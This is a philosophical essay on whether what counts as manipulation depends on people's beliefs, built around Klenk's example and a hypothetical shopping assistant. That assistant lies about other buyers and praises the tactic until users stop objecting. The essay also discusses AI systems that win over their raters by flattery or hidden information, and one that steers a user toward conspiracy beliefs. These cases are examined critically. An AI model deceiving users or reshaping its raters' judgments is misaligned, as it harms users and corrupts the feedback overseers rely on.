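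It is harder to say whether manipulation could exist if nobody had the concept. Khalidi thinks war could not exist without the concept of war, because war is organized violence conducted according to rules, and people could not have made those rules without thinking about war. But this reason doesn't apply to manipulation, because people can manipulate others without following any rules.

Manipulation also differs from money in that it can work without anyone thinking of it as manipulation. A bill buys things only if people accept it as payment. The father's words work on Janice because she loves her parents and dreads hurting them, and they would work equally well if nobody had ever thought to call this manipulation. They might work better, since someone who recognizes a guilt trip can prepare to resist it. This difference is the best reason to class manipulation with recession and racism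 rather than with money.

The main philosophical theories of manipulation also provide evidence against belief-dependence, but only weak evidence. They refer to what the target notices, what the influencer intends, or how much pressure he applies, but not to what the community accepts. Defenders of belief-dependence could reply that the philosophers have simply described the criteria that their own communities accept.

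Law is an exception. A legislature can define "manipulative practice" for a statute, and what officials accept then does determine what counts under it. Khalidi allows that the same category can have more and less conventional versions. Athens, for example, probably recognized the status of its permanent foreign residents, called metics, informally before the constitution of Cleisthenes formalized it in 508/7 BCE. A legal definition of manipulation would likewise formalize something that people already did to each other. If the definition left out the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, companies could use it without breaking that law, but their customers could still truly say that the companies had manipulated them.

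### A society with no word for manipulation

In an imaginary village, the language has words for lying and force but none for manipulation. A father there does what Janice's father did. He wants his grown daughter to give up a journey, so he tells her every evening how ill her mother will be with worry. He knows she will feel too guilty to go, and she stays home.

If each community's beliefs fix the criteria for its own members, then the father did not manipulate his daughter, because nobody in the village accepted any criteria for manipulation at the time. If the daughter later moved to a city and learned the word, she might say, "That is what my father did to me for years." On this view she would be wrong. It seems more plausible that she now has a word for something that happened to her. Khalidi makes a similar point about racism, which can exist in a society where neither the racists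 nor their victims have ever formulated the concept.

A defender of belief-dependence can avoid this result by saying that our beliefs fix the criteria, which we then apply everywhere, including to the village. On this view, the father did manipulate his daughter, because what he did meets the conditions we accept. But this gives up the comparison with money. We don't say that a society without money had money all along because its shells had the features we look for in coins. The revised view also makes disagreement hard to explain. If another community accepted different criteria and applied them to the village, each community would be right by its own standards, and neither could learn from the other that it had made a mistake.

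### A society that approves of manipulation

Suppose the merchants in a town admire anyone who can sell a buyer a carpet she doesn't want by playing on her vanity, and they praise this as skillful manipulation. They approve of manipulation, but they seem to recognize it by much the same criteria as people who condemn it. Their approval therefore gives a theorist no reason to change those criteria.

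The case is different if the merchants deny that flattering a buyer into a purchase is manipulation at all. They might be using the word for something else, or be wrong about their own conduct. One way to find out is to see what they say when they are the targets. If a merchant complains that his brother-in-law "worked on" him with flattery to get a loan, he recognizes the same kind of influence but exempts his own trade. People can make such exemptions because they profit from them, or because someone has persuaded them to. In Klenk's example, an AI system leads its users to regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. Under belief-dependence, an accepted exemption would be correct however people had come to accept it.

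### The argument from word use

There is nevertheless a serious case for belief-dependence, which begins with the fact that the word "manipulation" has its meaning only because people use it as they do. The same is true of "gold", but chemists could still discover that gold is the element with atomic number 79. According to causal theories of reference, which Thomasson discusses, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as certain samples, so everyone could be wrong about that nature.

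Manipulation may not have an underlying nature to discover. Marcia Baron doubts that it has core cases, because it is "too varied", and Kligman and Culver call the attempt to analyze it a "fruitless endeavour". Jongepier and Klenk think there are clear cases, such as Iago's, but leave open whether all cases share a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. They suggest that manipulation may instead show what William Alston calls "combinatorial vagueness", where a word's use depends on several conditions and no sharp line separates the combinations that are enough from those that aren't. If nothing unites guilt trips and subliminal advertising except that people call them both manipulation, it seems that people's usage must decide what manipulation is.

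The usual reply distinguishes a word's meaning from the nature of the thing it names. Usage determines which thing a word names, but it doesn't follow that usage determines what that thing is like, or that the thing changes when the usage does. One example is the word "knickers", whose history Thomasson mentions to make a different point. It was once short for knickerbockers, the loose men's breeches that became popular in the 1850s. It now also names women's underwear, but this new use didn't turn the breeches into underwear.

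If people stopped using "manipulation" for guilt trips, the sentence "guilt trips are manipulation" might become false because the word's meaning had changed. The father would still have done the same thing to Janice, and people who object to it would need another word for it. A theory of what "manipulation" used to mean would still be correct, though it might need a different name for its subject.

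This reply works best if the word's present usage picks out something definite. If it doesn't, people may have to settle the borderline cases by how they use the word. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, who notes that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain unless someone stipulates them, but geologists still study mountains. People can decide whether to call a 300-meter rise a mountain or a hill, but their decision doesn't change its height. Similarly, they may be able to decide whether to call a mild hint that someone is leaving too soon manipulation, but not whether the hint was hidden or whether the speaker cared about giving a good reason to stay.

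The argument from word use also doesn't fully support belief-dependence, because how people use a word is different from what they believe about the criteria for using it. Someone may say that manipulation has to be hidden and then call her mother's open sulking manipulative. If usage has authority, both her complaint and her definition count. Thomasson allows that even with money, acceptance may consist in treating certain things as money rather than believing an explicit principle. A defender of belief-dependence could say the same about manipulation, or could claim that only the judgments of informed people under good conditions fix the criteria. Either reply would change the original thesis.

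### The argument from social expectations

The other argument for belief-dependence is that manipulation may be partly a moral concept. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. For example, calling someone kind describes how she treats people and praises her for it. If manipulation is thick, calling an influence manipulative partly means that it is a bad way to influence someone, and what people regard as a bad way varies with what they expect of each other.

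In a market where everyone haggles, a buyer might say he has no interest in a rug and start to walk away, intending to come back. Few people would call this manipulation, but many would if he used the same trick on a friend who was selling him her bicycle and had asked him to name a fair price. His words and aim are the same in both cases, so the difference in judgment seems to come from social expectations.

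But expectations can change whether an act is manipulative without changing the criteria for manipulation. The rug seller expects the buyer to pretend and doesn't take him at his word. The friend trusts the buyer and forms a false belief about what the buyer is willing to pay. A single criterion, such as trickery, correctly classifies both cases. Whether the buyer manipulates them depends on what they believe about him, not on what anybody believes about manipulation.

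It is also doubtful that manipulation is a thick concept. Jongepier and Klenk point out that scientists manipulate their research subjects in experiments that ethics boards have approved, and that an audience may praise an artist for manipulating its feelings. One can reply that the word has a neutral sense in science and a critical sense elsewhere. But even if the critical sense includes badness, it follows that manipulation depends on people's beliefs only if we also assume that whatever a community believes to be bad is bad. Cruelty is a thick concept, but setting dogs on a chained bear is no less cruel when a town enjoys watching it.

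Social expectations may still enter into some of the criteria. If manipulation is pressure short of coercion, then by Kligman and Culver's standard the line between the two depends on how much resistance it is reasonable to expect, and communities may differ about that. Where children almost never defy their parents, a father's displeasure may leave his daughter no real choice, while elsewhere it would only make her feel guilty. A change in what people expect of daughters could therefore turn coercion into manipulation, even if nobody had changed their mind about what manipulation is. Manipulation again resembles a recession here, since people's beliefs about money and prices can bring on a recession even if they have no beliefs about recessions.

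## If an AI system changed what its users call manipulation, should the theory change?

Klenk's 2024 paper proposes a research agenda for designing generative AI that doesn't manipulate. One stage of the design process is to ask users and other affected people what they regard as manipulation. Klenk asks whether their answers should lead researchers to revise the criteria for manipulation. He casts doubt on the idea that people's beliefs determine the criteria by pointing out that people sometimes change their beliefs because somebody else wants them to.

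Klenk imagines an AI system that influences its users' views on what counts as manipulation. The users may come to think that it is legitimate persuasion to bypass their reason, influence them covertly and try to get them to make mistakes. He says designers and regulators should not take this as a reason to revise their theory of manipulation "entirely".

He uses the same word when he says the example illustrates that there are strong reasons to suspect that what people think doesn't entirely determine the criteria. The first hedge allows people's opinions to determine some of the criteria. The second allows a partial revision, though Klenk leaves open how that should work.

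### The argument in steps

Klenk gives the example in a few sentences and doesn't set out an argument in premises. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. If people's beliefs entirely determine the criteria for manipulation, then a kind of influence stops being manipulation once people believe that it isn't.
2. An AI system could get its users to believe that covertly inducing mistakes in them is legitimate persuasion.
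3. If it did, and went on influencing them in the same way, it would still be manipulating them.
4. So people's beliefs do not entirely determine the criteria.
5. If people's beliefs do not entirely determine the criteria, a change in those beliefs is not enough by itself to justify revising a theory of manipulation entirely.
6. So designers and regulators should not revise their theory entirely just because the system has changed its users' minds.

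The first four steps are about what manipulation is, and the last two are about what a theorist should do. The fifth step needs some defense, because beliefs can be evidence for something they don't determine. A thermometer doesn't determine the temperature, but a new reading is normally a good reason to change one's mind about it. The users' new opinion might likewise be a good reason to change the theory.

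One answer is that it shouldn't, because the system might have produced this opinion whether or not it was manipulating anyone. Holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading, but the new reading isn't evidence about the weather. This answer supports a stronger conclusion than Klenk's, which is that the users' new opinion doesn't justify even a small revision to the theory. But it depends on how the system changed its users' minds, which Klenk doesn't specify.

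### A worked example

Suppose a shopping assistant has 100 users. Whenever a user hesitates over a purchase, the assistant falsely tells her that three other people are about to buy the same item. Each user gets this message ten times a month.

In January, researchers describe the tactic to the users without mentioning that the assistant uses it, and 90 of them call it manipulation. Over the next few months, the assistant often praises shops that send such "friendly reminders". When the researchers ask again in July, only 20 users call it manipulation. The assistant still sends the message as often as before, and the users still believe it and buy things because of it.

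| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Users who call the tactic manipulation | 90 | 20 |
| Messages sent in the month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Manipulative messages, if each user's belief settles her own case | 900 | 200 |
| Manipulative messages, if the majority's belief settles every case | 1,000 | 0 |
| Manipulative messages, if manipulation is hidden influence | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If beliefs entirely determine the criteria, then manipulation has fallen by 78% or disappeared, depending on whose beliefs count. A rival company might respond to the same January survey by no longer sending the message to 70 of the 90 users who object to it. If each user's belief determines whether the messages she receives are manipulative, the rival has also cut its manipulative messages from 900 to 200. A regulator who accepted this version of belief-dependence would have to credit both companies with the same improvement,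 even though the first company is still lying to all its users.

The example resembles how developers train AI systems. Klenk discusses a proposal to have people label a system's outputs as more or less manipulative and then train the system on their labels. He objects that people have a questionable record of noticing manipulation. Another problem is that the system could improve its score by changing what the labelers call manipulation rather than by manipulating less. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns that training on human ratings may lead a language model to win over its raters by any available means, such as flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

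The example has to hold constant both the assistant's conduct and the way it fools users. Suppose the assistant admitted that the message was always false, and users stopped believing it. On a hidden-influence theory, the same message would then no longer manipulate them. Klenk objects that, on this theory, manipulation would "cease to exist" once someone exposed it, but a theory can reasonably take account of what the target knows. So manipulation doesn't have to continue just because the influencer keeps doing the same thing. The claim that the assistant is still manipulating people in July is plausible because they are still being fooled in the same way, and only their opinion of the tactic has changed.

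### Does the verdict assume what it should prove?

Someone who thinks that beliefs determine the criteria will say that the assistant isn't manipulating anyone in July. She may add that insisting otherwise means applying January's criteria to July, which she thinks nobody is entitled to do.

Klenk's wording makes him more vulnerable to this charge. He describes the influence as covert, bypassing reason and inducing mistakes, each of which is a criterion from an existing theory of manipulation. Readers who accept one of those theories will conclude that the manipulation continues. But Klenk himself thinks that covertness and bypassing reason are unreliable criteria. For example, people often believe what a trusted source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and he doubts that this is manipulation. So by his own account, users who decide that such influence can be legitimate may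 have learned something.

The worked example avoids this problem because it describes what the assistant does without using any theory's criterion. The verdict that the assistant is still manipulating people contradicts belief-dependence, just as any counterexample contradicts the theory it is aimed at. This isn't circular if people have reason to accept the verdict before choosing a theory.

Enoch (2014), in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, offers a way to check whether something depends on our attitudes. He borrows a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because spinach is yucky to the child only because he dislikes it. But it isn't funny when a woman is glad she didn't grow up in the Middle Ages because she would have believed, falsely, that the earth is at the center of the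 universe.

One of the users might say in January, "I'm glad the assistant hasn't changed my mind about those messages, because then I'd think they were fine, and they're manipulation." This sounds more like the remark about astronomy than the one about spinach. Another of Enoch's tests gives a similar result. Top hats would not be out of fashion if everyone wore them, but smoking would still cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. The assistant's messages seem more like smoking.

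Enoch warns that such tests show only what people are trying to describe. A Catholic's religious beliefs may pass them without being true. Here, the tests suggest that people talk about manipulation as something they could all be wrong about. This doesn't refute belief-dependence, but its defenders have to explain why people would talk like this if belief-dependence were true.

The tests may also be detecting wrongness rather than manipulation. Enoch devised them for morality, and a lie about other customers is wrong whatever anyone calls it. The two are easier to separate when the manipulation seems justified, as with the FBI interrogator and the terrorist. If everyone came to regard the interrogator's trick as ordinary questioning, it seems that he would still have manipulated the terrorist, although this is less obvious than it is for the shopping assistant.

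If belief-dependence lets people apply their own criteria everywhere, it would pass the tests, since people in January could truly say that the assistant will still be manipulating its users in July. But users in July could just as truly say that it wasn't manipulating them in January, and the beliefs themselves give no reason to prefer the ones held in January.

### Are shaped judgments the only ones that lose authority?

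People's judgments might determine the criteria for manipulation except when the influencer has tampered with them. Similarly, votes decide elections, even though the count doesn't show who won if someone has stuffed the ballot boxes. On this view, Klenk's example would discredit July's survey but leave the authority of all other judgments intact.

This objection is largely right. The example refutes the view that people's beliefs determine the criteria regardless of how those beliefs were formed, but not the view that the criteria depend on judgments people make without interference.

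Klenk could reply that elections are a poor comparison, because election law defines fraud independently of the votes being counted. Someone who excludes judgments that people were manipulated into has to know what manipulation is before she can find out what people think it is. She could avoid this circle by describing the interference differently, for instance by excluding judgments that people got from someone who profits from them. But then the criteria would depend partly on where a judgment came from and not entirely on what people think, so Klenk's hedged claim would still hold.

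Carroll and colleagues show why it is risky to favor either earlier or later judgments as a rule, which is a reason not to count only the January judgments. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. "Final Alice" is happy with the result, while "initial Alice" would find it horrifying and manipulative.

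Counting later judgments can encourage this kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. By Bob's original standards, the first step is worth -100 points. Once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. After three steps his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each moment will convert him despite his initial objection.

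Counting only the initial judgments has a different drawback, because it ignores what people learn later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because its user, Charlie, endorsed them at the start. They compare eight rules for deciding whose standards an AI system should serve. Each rule either allows undesirable influence or is impractically cautious, sometimes so much so that the system's best option is to do nothing.

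They also point out that the fall from 90 to 20 could have been progress, which would make the influence look desirable. Suppose the message truthfully stated how many items were left in stock, and in January the users called it manipulation because its purpose was to sell something. By July they had realized that a price tag would also be manipulation by that standard, so they dropped the standard. A theorist who kept the January standard would then be preserving a mistake.

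### Good arguments and covert means

We can't tell from the numbers whether users have learned something or been corrupted, so it seems to matter how the assistant changed their minds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, in which honest and rational arguments lead people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, but the distinction is contentious in practice.

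If the assistant only repeated the phrase "friendly reminder" until users adopted it, the users have no new reason for their opinion, and a theorist has nothing to evaluate. But the assistant might have argued that everyone knows shops exaggerate, so nobody believes the messages, and that a pretense that fools nobody isn't manipulation. It might have compared this to haggling, where a rug seller knows that a buyer who walks away is probably coming back.

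That is a serious argument, and a theorist can check it. It fails here because the users do believe the messages. If it had succeeded, she might have had to revise her theory, but her reason would have been the argument itself, which would have been equally good if only one user had accepted it. The agreement of 70 users would add little, because they all heard the argument from the same source. So even when the system persuades people rationally, their change of mind alone doesn't justify a revision.

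On Klenk's own account, an assistant that chooses its arguments only because they work is manipulating its users even if the arguments are sound, like the politician who defends the environment just to win votes. A theorist shouldn't dismiss a sound argument because it came from such an assistant, but she has reason to look for the counterarguments the assistant left out.

### A new belief or a new meaning?

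The users may have begun to use the word "manipulation" for something narrower, such as threats, without forming any new belief about manipulation itself. In that case, when they say in July that "it isn't manipulation," they mean that the assistant doesn't threaten anyone, which they already believed in January. The example would then not show that a system can change what people believe about manipulation.

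McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, distinguish a change of view from a change of topic. John Rawls changed his views about justice, and physicists in the early twentieth century changed theirs about the atom. But if people started using "justice" to mean shoes, they would have changed the topic. Other cases are less clear. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the idea that being just means treating one's friends well and one's enemies badly, which could be a bizarre view about justice or a theory of some other subject.

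This distinction matters in conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and deliberately changing concepts. As Sundell (2020) puts it in *Changing the Subject*, critics of such projects say that someone who asks about the F's and gets an answer about the G's hasn't had his question answered. The researchers would have this problem if they asked about manipulation in July and got answers about threats.

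One person can't easily change the topic without meaning to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge argues that what someone's thoughts represent isn't determined by that person alone, and can depend on what she has learned from other people. A user who learned the word "manipulation" from her parents, and still means what they mean by it, can be wrong about what it covers.

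A community can change the topic without anyone intending it, though. *Proper name change* (1998) discusses a case from the philosopher Gareth Evans. "Madagascar" originally named a part of Africa. Marco Polo applied it to an island off the coast because he wrongly thought he was following local usage, and it is now the island's name. If an AI system talked to millions of people, what "manipulation" refers to might change in the same way.

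The researchers could find out what has happened by looking at how users react when they discover there were no other buyers. If they are angry, warn their friends and complain that the assistant "played" them, they probably still have the old concept but express it in other words. If they also think that a brother who used the same trick on them would have been fair, it is more likely that their view has changed.

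There may not always be a clear answer. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri 2021) describes a journalist who reads two sets of reports on a prisoner. The United Nations reports define torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department reports require pain that rises to the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. The prisoner suffered organ failure, so both sets state that he was tortured. In one sense they say the same thing, but in another they don't, because they would have contradicted each other if his organs had not failed. Belleri thinks nothing settles whether they are about the same topic.

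A common suggestion is that the topic stays the same as long as the concept keeps its function. The concept of a family, for example, covers more kinds of household than it once did, but people still use it to keep track of how they organize domestic life. Belleri replies that the answer depends on how broadly one describes the function. McPherson and Plunkett recommend using the context to decide which kinds of continuity matter. Researchers who compare two surveys need the word to mean the same in both, while a campaigner who wants the assistant to stop lying can accept some change in the word's meaning.

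A theorist has no reason to revise her theory, whether the AI system has changed what its users mean by "manipulation" or what they believe about manipulation. If the meaning has changed, the users' answers are no longer about what her theory describes. If their beliefs have changed, the new beliefs may be false.

A defender of belief-dependence could still use the distinction to resist Klenk's argument by saying that the word gets a new meaning whenever people accept new criteria. Then "the messages are manipulation" is true in January, "the messages aren't manipulation" is true in July, and there is no counterexample. But then nobody could ever change their mind about the criteria for manipulation. A theorist who gave up the hidden-influence criterion after hearing about guilt trips would only have started talking about something else. If Rawls could change his mind about justice, a theorist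 should be able to change her mind about manipulation.

### If everyone's views are shaped

Advertisements, consumer magazines and parents had also shaped the views of the 90 users who objected in January. A government can teach schoolchildren that foreign broadcasts manipulate people while its own broadcasts inform them. Philosophers shape views too, and a student who reads Klenk may start to call an exhausting cancellation process manipulation. If judgments shaped by others have no authority, then perhaps no judgment has any, including the judgment that the assistant is still manipulating its users.

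Carroll and colleagues face a similar difficulty in defining influence. They write that anyone who says a system influenced someone has to answer the question "relative to what?" They compare what happens to a person's standards with how those standards would have developed without the system, but they admit that this natural development isn't guaranteed to be perfect. Similarly, January's judgments are free of the assistant's influence but not of everyone else's.

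The argument against relying on July's survey requires only that the influencer didn't produce the judgments about his own influence, even if something else shaped them. Advertising may have distorted what people think about advertising, but it is less likely to have distorted what they think about a father who makes his daughter feel guilty. Theorists should also be wary of opinions about advertising that advertisers have shaped, so the objection extends the argument to more cases rather than defeating it. Likewise, if a philosophy professor teaches his own theory of manipulation for a semester and then polls the class, the result is poor evidence for the theory.

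It also helps that the people who shape our views want different things. Retailers want customers to tolerate false messages about other buyers, while consumer groups want customers to resent such messages. If people who have listened to one side agree with people who have listened to the other, neither side's influence explains the agreement. This reply would be much weaker if nearly everyone discussed nearly everything with a single AI system, because that system could also shape what people think of its critics. Theorists would then have to rely more on older records and on arguments they can check for themselves.

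### The conclusion the argument supports

Suppose the people or systems behind an influence have changed how others judge it, and would have done so whether or not it was manipulative. That change alone gives a theorist no reason to revise her theory, or even her verdict on a single tactic. Full belief-dependence is implausible because it would require her to accept the new judgments anyway.

This conclusion is stronger than Klenk's in one respect, since he rules out only an entire revision. But it applies only to judgments with this kind of history. It leaves open whether judgments formed in better circumstances determine some or even all of the criteria, and it doesn't show that the designers' January theory was correct.

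Designers and regulators may still have practical reasons to respond to the July survey. Klenk allows that such reasons might count in choosing a conception of manipulation, and notes that calling an application manipulative can be useful because it brings public scrutiny. The word won't bring that scrutiny if the public thinks it refers only to threats. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) accepts that changing the topic can leave people with merely verbal disputes, but argues that the risk is often worth taking. A regulator could avoid the risk by changing the label instead. "This assistant may manipulate you" would mislead the July users, so she might require "This assistant invents other buyers to get you to spend money", and the rule would still cover all 1,000 messages.

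## Could manipulation be what people would judge manipulative under good conditions?

A defender of lay judgment can stop relying on July's survey and keep most of her position. Seventy users stopped objecting to invented buyers because their shopping assistant kept praising the practice, and she can say that opinions acquired this way never had any authority. On her view, an influence is manipulative because people would judge it manipulative if they were well placed to judge.

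On what philosophers call a response-dependent account, an influence is manipulative if and only if suitable judges in suitable conditions would judge it manipulative.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, originally 1989) defines value in a similar way. Roughly, values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis points out that this leaves open which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Response-dependent accounts of manipulation have to answer the same two questions.

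These accounts differ from belief-dependence because they rely on people's verdicts about cases, not their beliefs about the criteria. If someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence calls her mother's open sulking manipulative, her verdict counts even though it conflicts with her definition. She also doesn't need to have heard of the accounts' formula. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* quotes Philip Pettit's remark that such formulas belong to theorists, who use them to describe a practice that other people learn from examples and corrections.

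The formula also gives a more plausible result for the village that has no word for manipulation. No villager could have called the father's guilt trip manipulative, but judges who have the concept could, so he did manipulate his daughter.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks an act is pious because the gods love it. The philosopher Crispin Wright asks the same question about judgments in general. When people judge well, do they detect a fact that was already there, or does their judgment create the fact?

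The formula leaves this question open. Klenk, for example, could accept it while holding that manipulation is indifference to the target's reasons, if he thought well-placed judges would always recognize such indifference. The influence would then be manipulative independently of their judgments. A response-dependent account requires Euthyphro's answer, that the judgments make the influence manipulative.

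Wright thinks Euthyphro's answer is right for color. On his account, a surface's color is determined by the judgment of the best judge, an attentive person with normal sight who sees the surface in plain view, in light like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer day. Shape is different, because we can measure the sides and angles of a tile that looks square, and if the
measurements disagree with how it looks, we go by the measurements. We know only from experience that careful looking and careful measuring usually agree, so our visual judgments track shape rather than determine it.

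Manipulation doesn't fit either model well. A company's internal emails might show that it would have kept its six cancellation screens whether or not they gave anyone a reason to stay. Reading the emails resembles taking a measurement, but people judging under good conditions would already have read them. They could still disagree about whether the company's indifference makes the screens manipulative, and no further measurement would settle that.

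On the other hand, someone who calls a rug red can add little except that it looks red, whereas someone who says that Janice's father manipulated her can give reasons, such as that he knew how guilty she would feel and kept at it all weekend. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, similarly objects to comparing values with colors, arguing that a responsible person appreciates values in light of several moral considerations, which is not how we respond to a color. If people have reasons for judging an influence manipulative, it is natural to think that the facts they cite make it manipulative, and that people only recognize this when they judge it so. A defender of response-dependence can reply that only people's verdicts settle how much each consideration counts. This reply is most convincing if manipulation is a cluster concept, with no strict definition that could settle this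 instead.

The formula also needs careful wording. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If someone turned on the light to judge its color, it would turn green, so the judgment would be wrong about its color in the dark. Wright solves this by applying the formula only where good conditions already hold.

Hidden influence raises a similar problem. To judge the assistant's message well, a user has to know that the other buyers don't exist, but once she knows that, the message no longer fools her. Wright's solution would exclude most hidden influences if the judge had to be the target. It is better for the judge to be an onlooker who knows the facts and considers what the message did to someone who didn't know them.

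### Normal judges

The simplest version of the account relies on normal judges, meaning ordinary adults who know what the influencer did, what he wanted and what the target knew, and who have time to think. Researchers could find such people and ask them.

Giving judges the facts corrects some of the assistant's influence on their judgments. A user who accepts the messages because she thinks nobody believes them would learn that most people do. But another user may have heard the phrase "friendly reminder" so often that she no longer minds being lied to about other buyers, even when she knows all the facts. If assistants like this one had talked to most of the population, she would be a normal judge. Under the account, the messages would then no longer be manipulative, which is the conclusion it was supposed to avoid.

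Simon Blackburn objects to comparing moral values with colors for a similar reason. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, he writes, it still would not be permissible, and the change would only mean that "everybody has deteriorated". A theorist who wants to say that the July users have deteriorated too needs a standard other than what is normal in July.

### Idealized judges

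A second version appeals to judges who are better than normal because they know all the relevant facts, pay attention and reason without mistakes. But the user who has got used to "friendly reminders" may meet this standard too, since she can know every fact about the messages, hold a consistent set of opinions and still not object.

To exclude her, a theorist has to say more about what good judgment requires. Smith (1989) does this for moral rightness in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium as Lewis's paper. He argues that such a theorist should say an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it if he deliberated according to certain principles of reason, which correspond to moral principles. One such principle is that if someone is in pain and you can do something to relieve it, doing so is at least prima facie desirable.

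A corresponding principle for manipulation might be that inventing facts to hurry a buyer is a reason to call the influence manipulative. A judge who reasons from this principle will see a reason to object to the messages, whatever the assistant has told her. But a theorist who has the principle can apply it without asking what any judge would say. The ideal judge is then reliable because she follows the right principles, which is Socrates' answer and not Euthyphro's.

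Smith accepts that there may be no valid principles of this kind. If there are none, he says, all judgments that an act is right are strictly speaking false, though we might respond by revising our concept of rightness. If the same reasoning applied to manipulation, nobody would ever have manipulated anyone, which is much harder to believe than that some theory of ideal judges is mistaken.

Idealized judges might also disagree. Frank Jackson and Pettit, who defend a response-dependent view, allow that observers may not converge on any property, even in favorable conditions. Such disagreement would be tolerable if it affected only borderline cases, such as a chatbot's mild hint that someone is leaving too soon. But it would be a serious problem if judges who grew up with different ideas about family duty disagreed about Janice's father.

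### Judges as they actually are now

The third version holds the judges' dispositions fixed. In Peter Railton's definition, something is red if it would give an impression of redness to normal humans "as they actually are", in actual normal circumstances. Wright similarly imagines a world where everyone has suddenly gone color-blind. People there would judge colors differently, but the colors need not have changed, because they depend on how we would judge with the eyesight we actually have.

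Philosophers call this device rigidifying. Lewis discusses it, as do Davies and Humberstone (1980), in *Two notions of necessity*, who study how the word "actually" works in statements about what might have been. Applied to the shopping assistant in January, the device works as follows:

1. An influence is manipulative if and only if people as they actually are now, in January, would judge it manipulative once they knew the facts.
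2. As they are in January, most people would judge the assistant's message manipulative.
3. Imagine that by July the assistant has changed most of its users' minds, but that it still sends the message and they still believe it.
4. What matters for the July messages is how people would judge them with the dispositions they have in January.
5. With those dispositions, they would object to the July messages just as they object to the January ones.
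6. So the July messages are manipulative too.

This blocks Klenk's AI example while keeping the claim that human judgment determines what manipulation is. But it works only for someone who uses the formula in January. Someone who repeats it in July means people as they actually are in July. By her standard, the messages aren't manipulative, and they weren't in January either. The earlier attempt to apply our own beliefs about manipulation everywhere had the same weakness.

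A theorist can prevent this by writing a date into the account, such as January 2026, but she then has to say why she chose it. She can't say that people at that time judged correctly, because her account defines a correct judgment as one that her chosen judges would make. A better reason would be that the assistant had not yet influenced anyone by then, but advertisers, schools and governments had. If she chose a date before modern advertising, her judges might include people who saw nothing wrong with a husband who always got his way by sulking.

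A fixed date also seems to rule out learning, since nobody could discover that people in January were wrong. A good partial reply is that the account fixes how people were disposed to judge, not the verdicts they had already reached. Suppose the January users judged a truthful message about how many items are left in stock to be manipulative, but would have changed their minds if someone had pointed out that their objection applied equally to price tags. Then, on this account, the message was never manipulative, and a theorist could discover in July that the January verdict was wrong.

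The reply doesn't cover every way of learning. Some people might see what is wrong with the husband's sulking only after years of living with someone like him, and no argument would have convinced them beforehand. If the date falls before those years, the account implies that their later judgment is wrong. Blackburn's point also applies in the other direction, because people can improve as well as deteriorate, and a fixed date excludes both kinds of change.

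### What a user would endorse with information and time

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a similar standard for AI systems. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the user's behavior further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been given all the available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it.

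He keeps these conditions modest. "Available" means available to the public, for instance on the internet. He doesn't assume the user reasons well or draws the right conclusions from this information, because he wants conditions that researchers could come close to creating. He also wants to avoid controversial claims about what is rational or good, since developers and regulators could use them to justify steering people for their own benefit.

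Tarsney asks what a better-informed version of the user would endorse for the actual user, which can differ from what that version would do herself. For example, someone about to buy a used car may be wise to have a mechanic look at it first, while a better-informed version of her might already have all the information she needs.

Suppose 100 users hesitate over the same coat. Left alone, 20 would buy it, but the message about other buyers raises this to 45. When researchers give the users the relevant information and a week to think, 22 endorse buying it. The message has therefore moved purchases away from what users would endorse. Tarsney suggests comparing people's choices in these three situations to evaluate AI systems, but he thinks it unrealistic on a large scale because testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work.

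Tarsney's test doesn't depend on what people think manipulation is, so it gives the same result even if the assistant has taught users to call its messages friendly reminders, as long as they still don't want coats they bought because of a lie. In this respect, it handles Klenk's example better than an account that relies on judgments about manipulation.

The test is less reliable if the assistant changes what users want. Alice asked her AI assistant to help her eat well, but she ends up happy with unhealthy food after it soothes her worries. More information and time might not change her mind, and the definition doesn't specify whether her earlier or later preferences count. Another weakness is that the test is limited to public information. If only the company knows that nobody else wants the coat, a user who had read everything on the internet might still believe the message and endorse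 the purchase.

The definition is also both too broad and too narrow as a description of manipulation. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong closing time for a shop and she rushes there, the definition counts this as manipulation because it moves her away from what she would endorse, but most people would call it a mistake. Now suppose a chatbot pleads with a lonely user to go to the gym and makes him feel guilty until he goes. If he would endorse going, the definition doesn't count the pleading as manipulative with respect to that choice, even though Tarsney wants to avoid approving of paternalism by AI systems. His separate definition of deception wouldn't cover the pleading either if the chatbot gave him no misleading beliefs.

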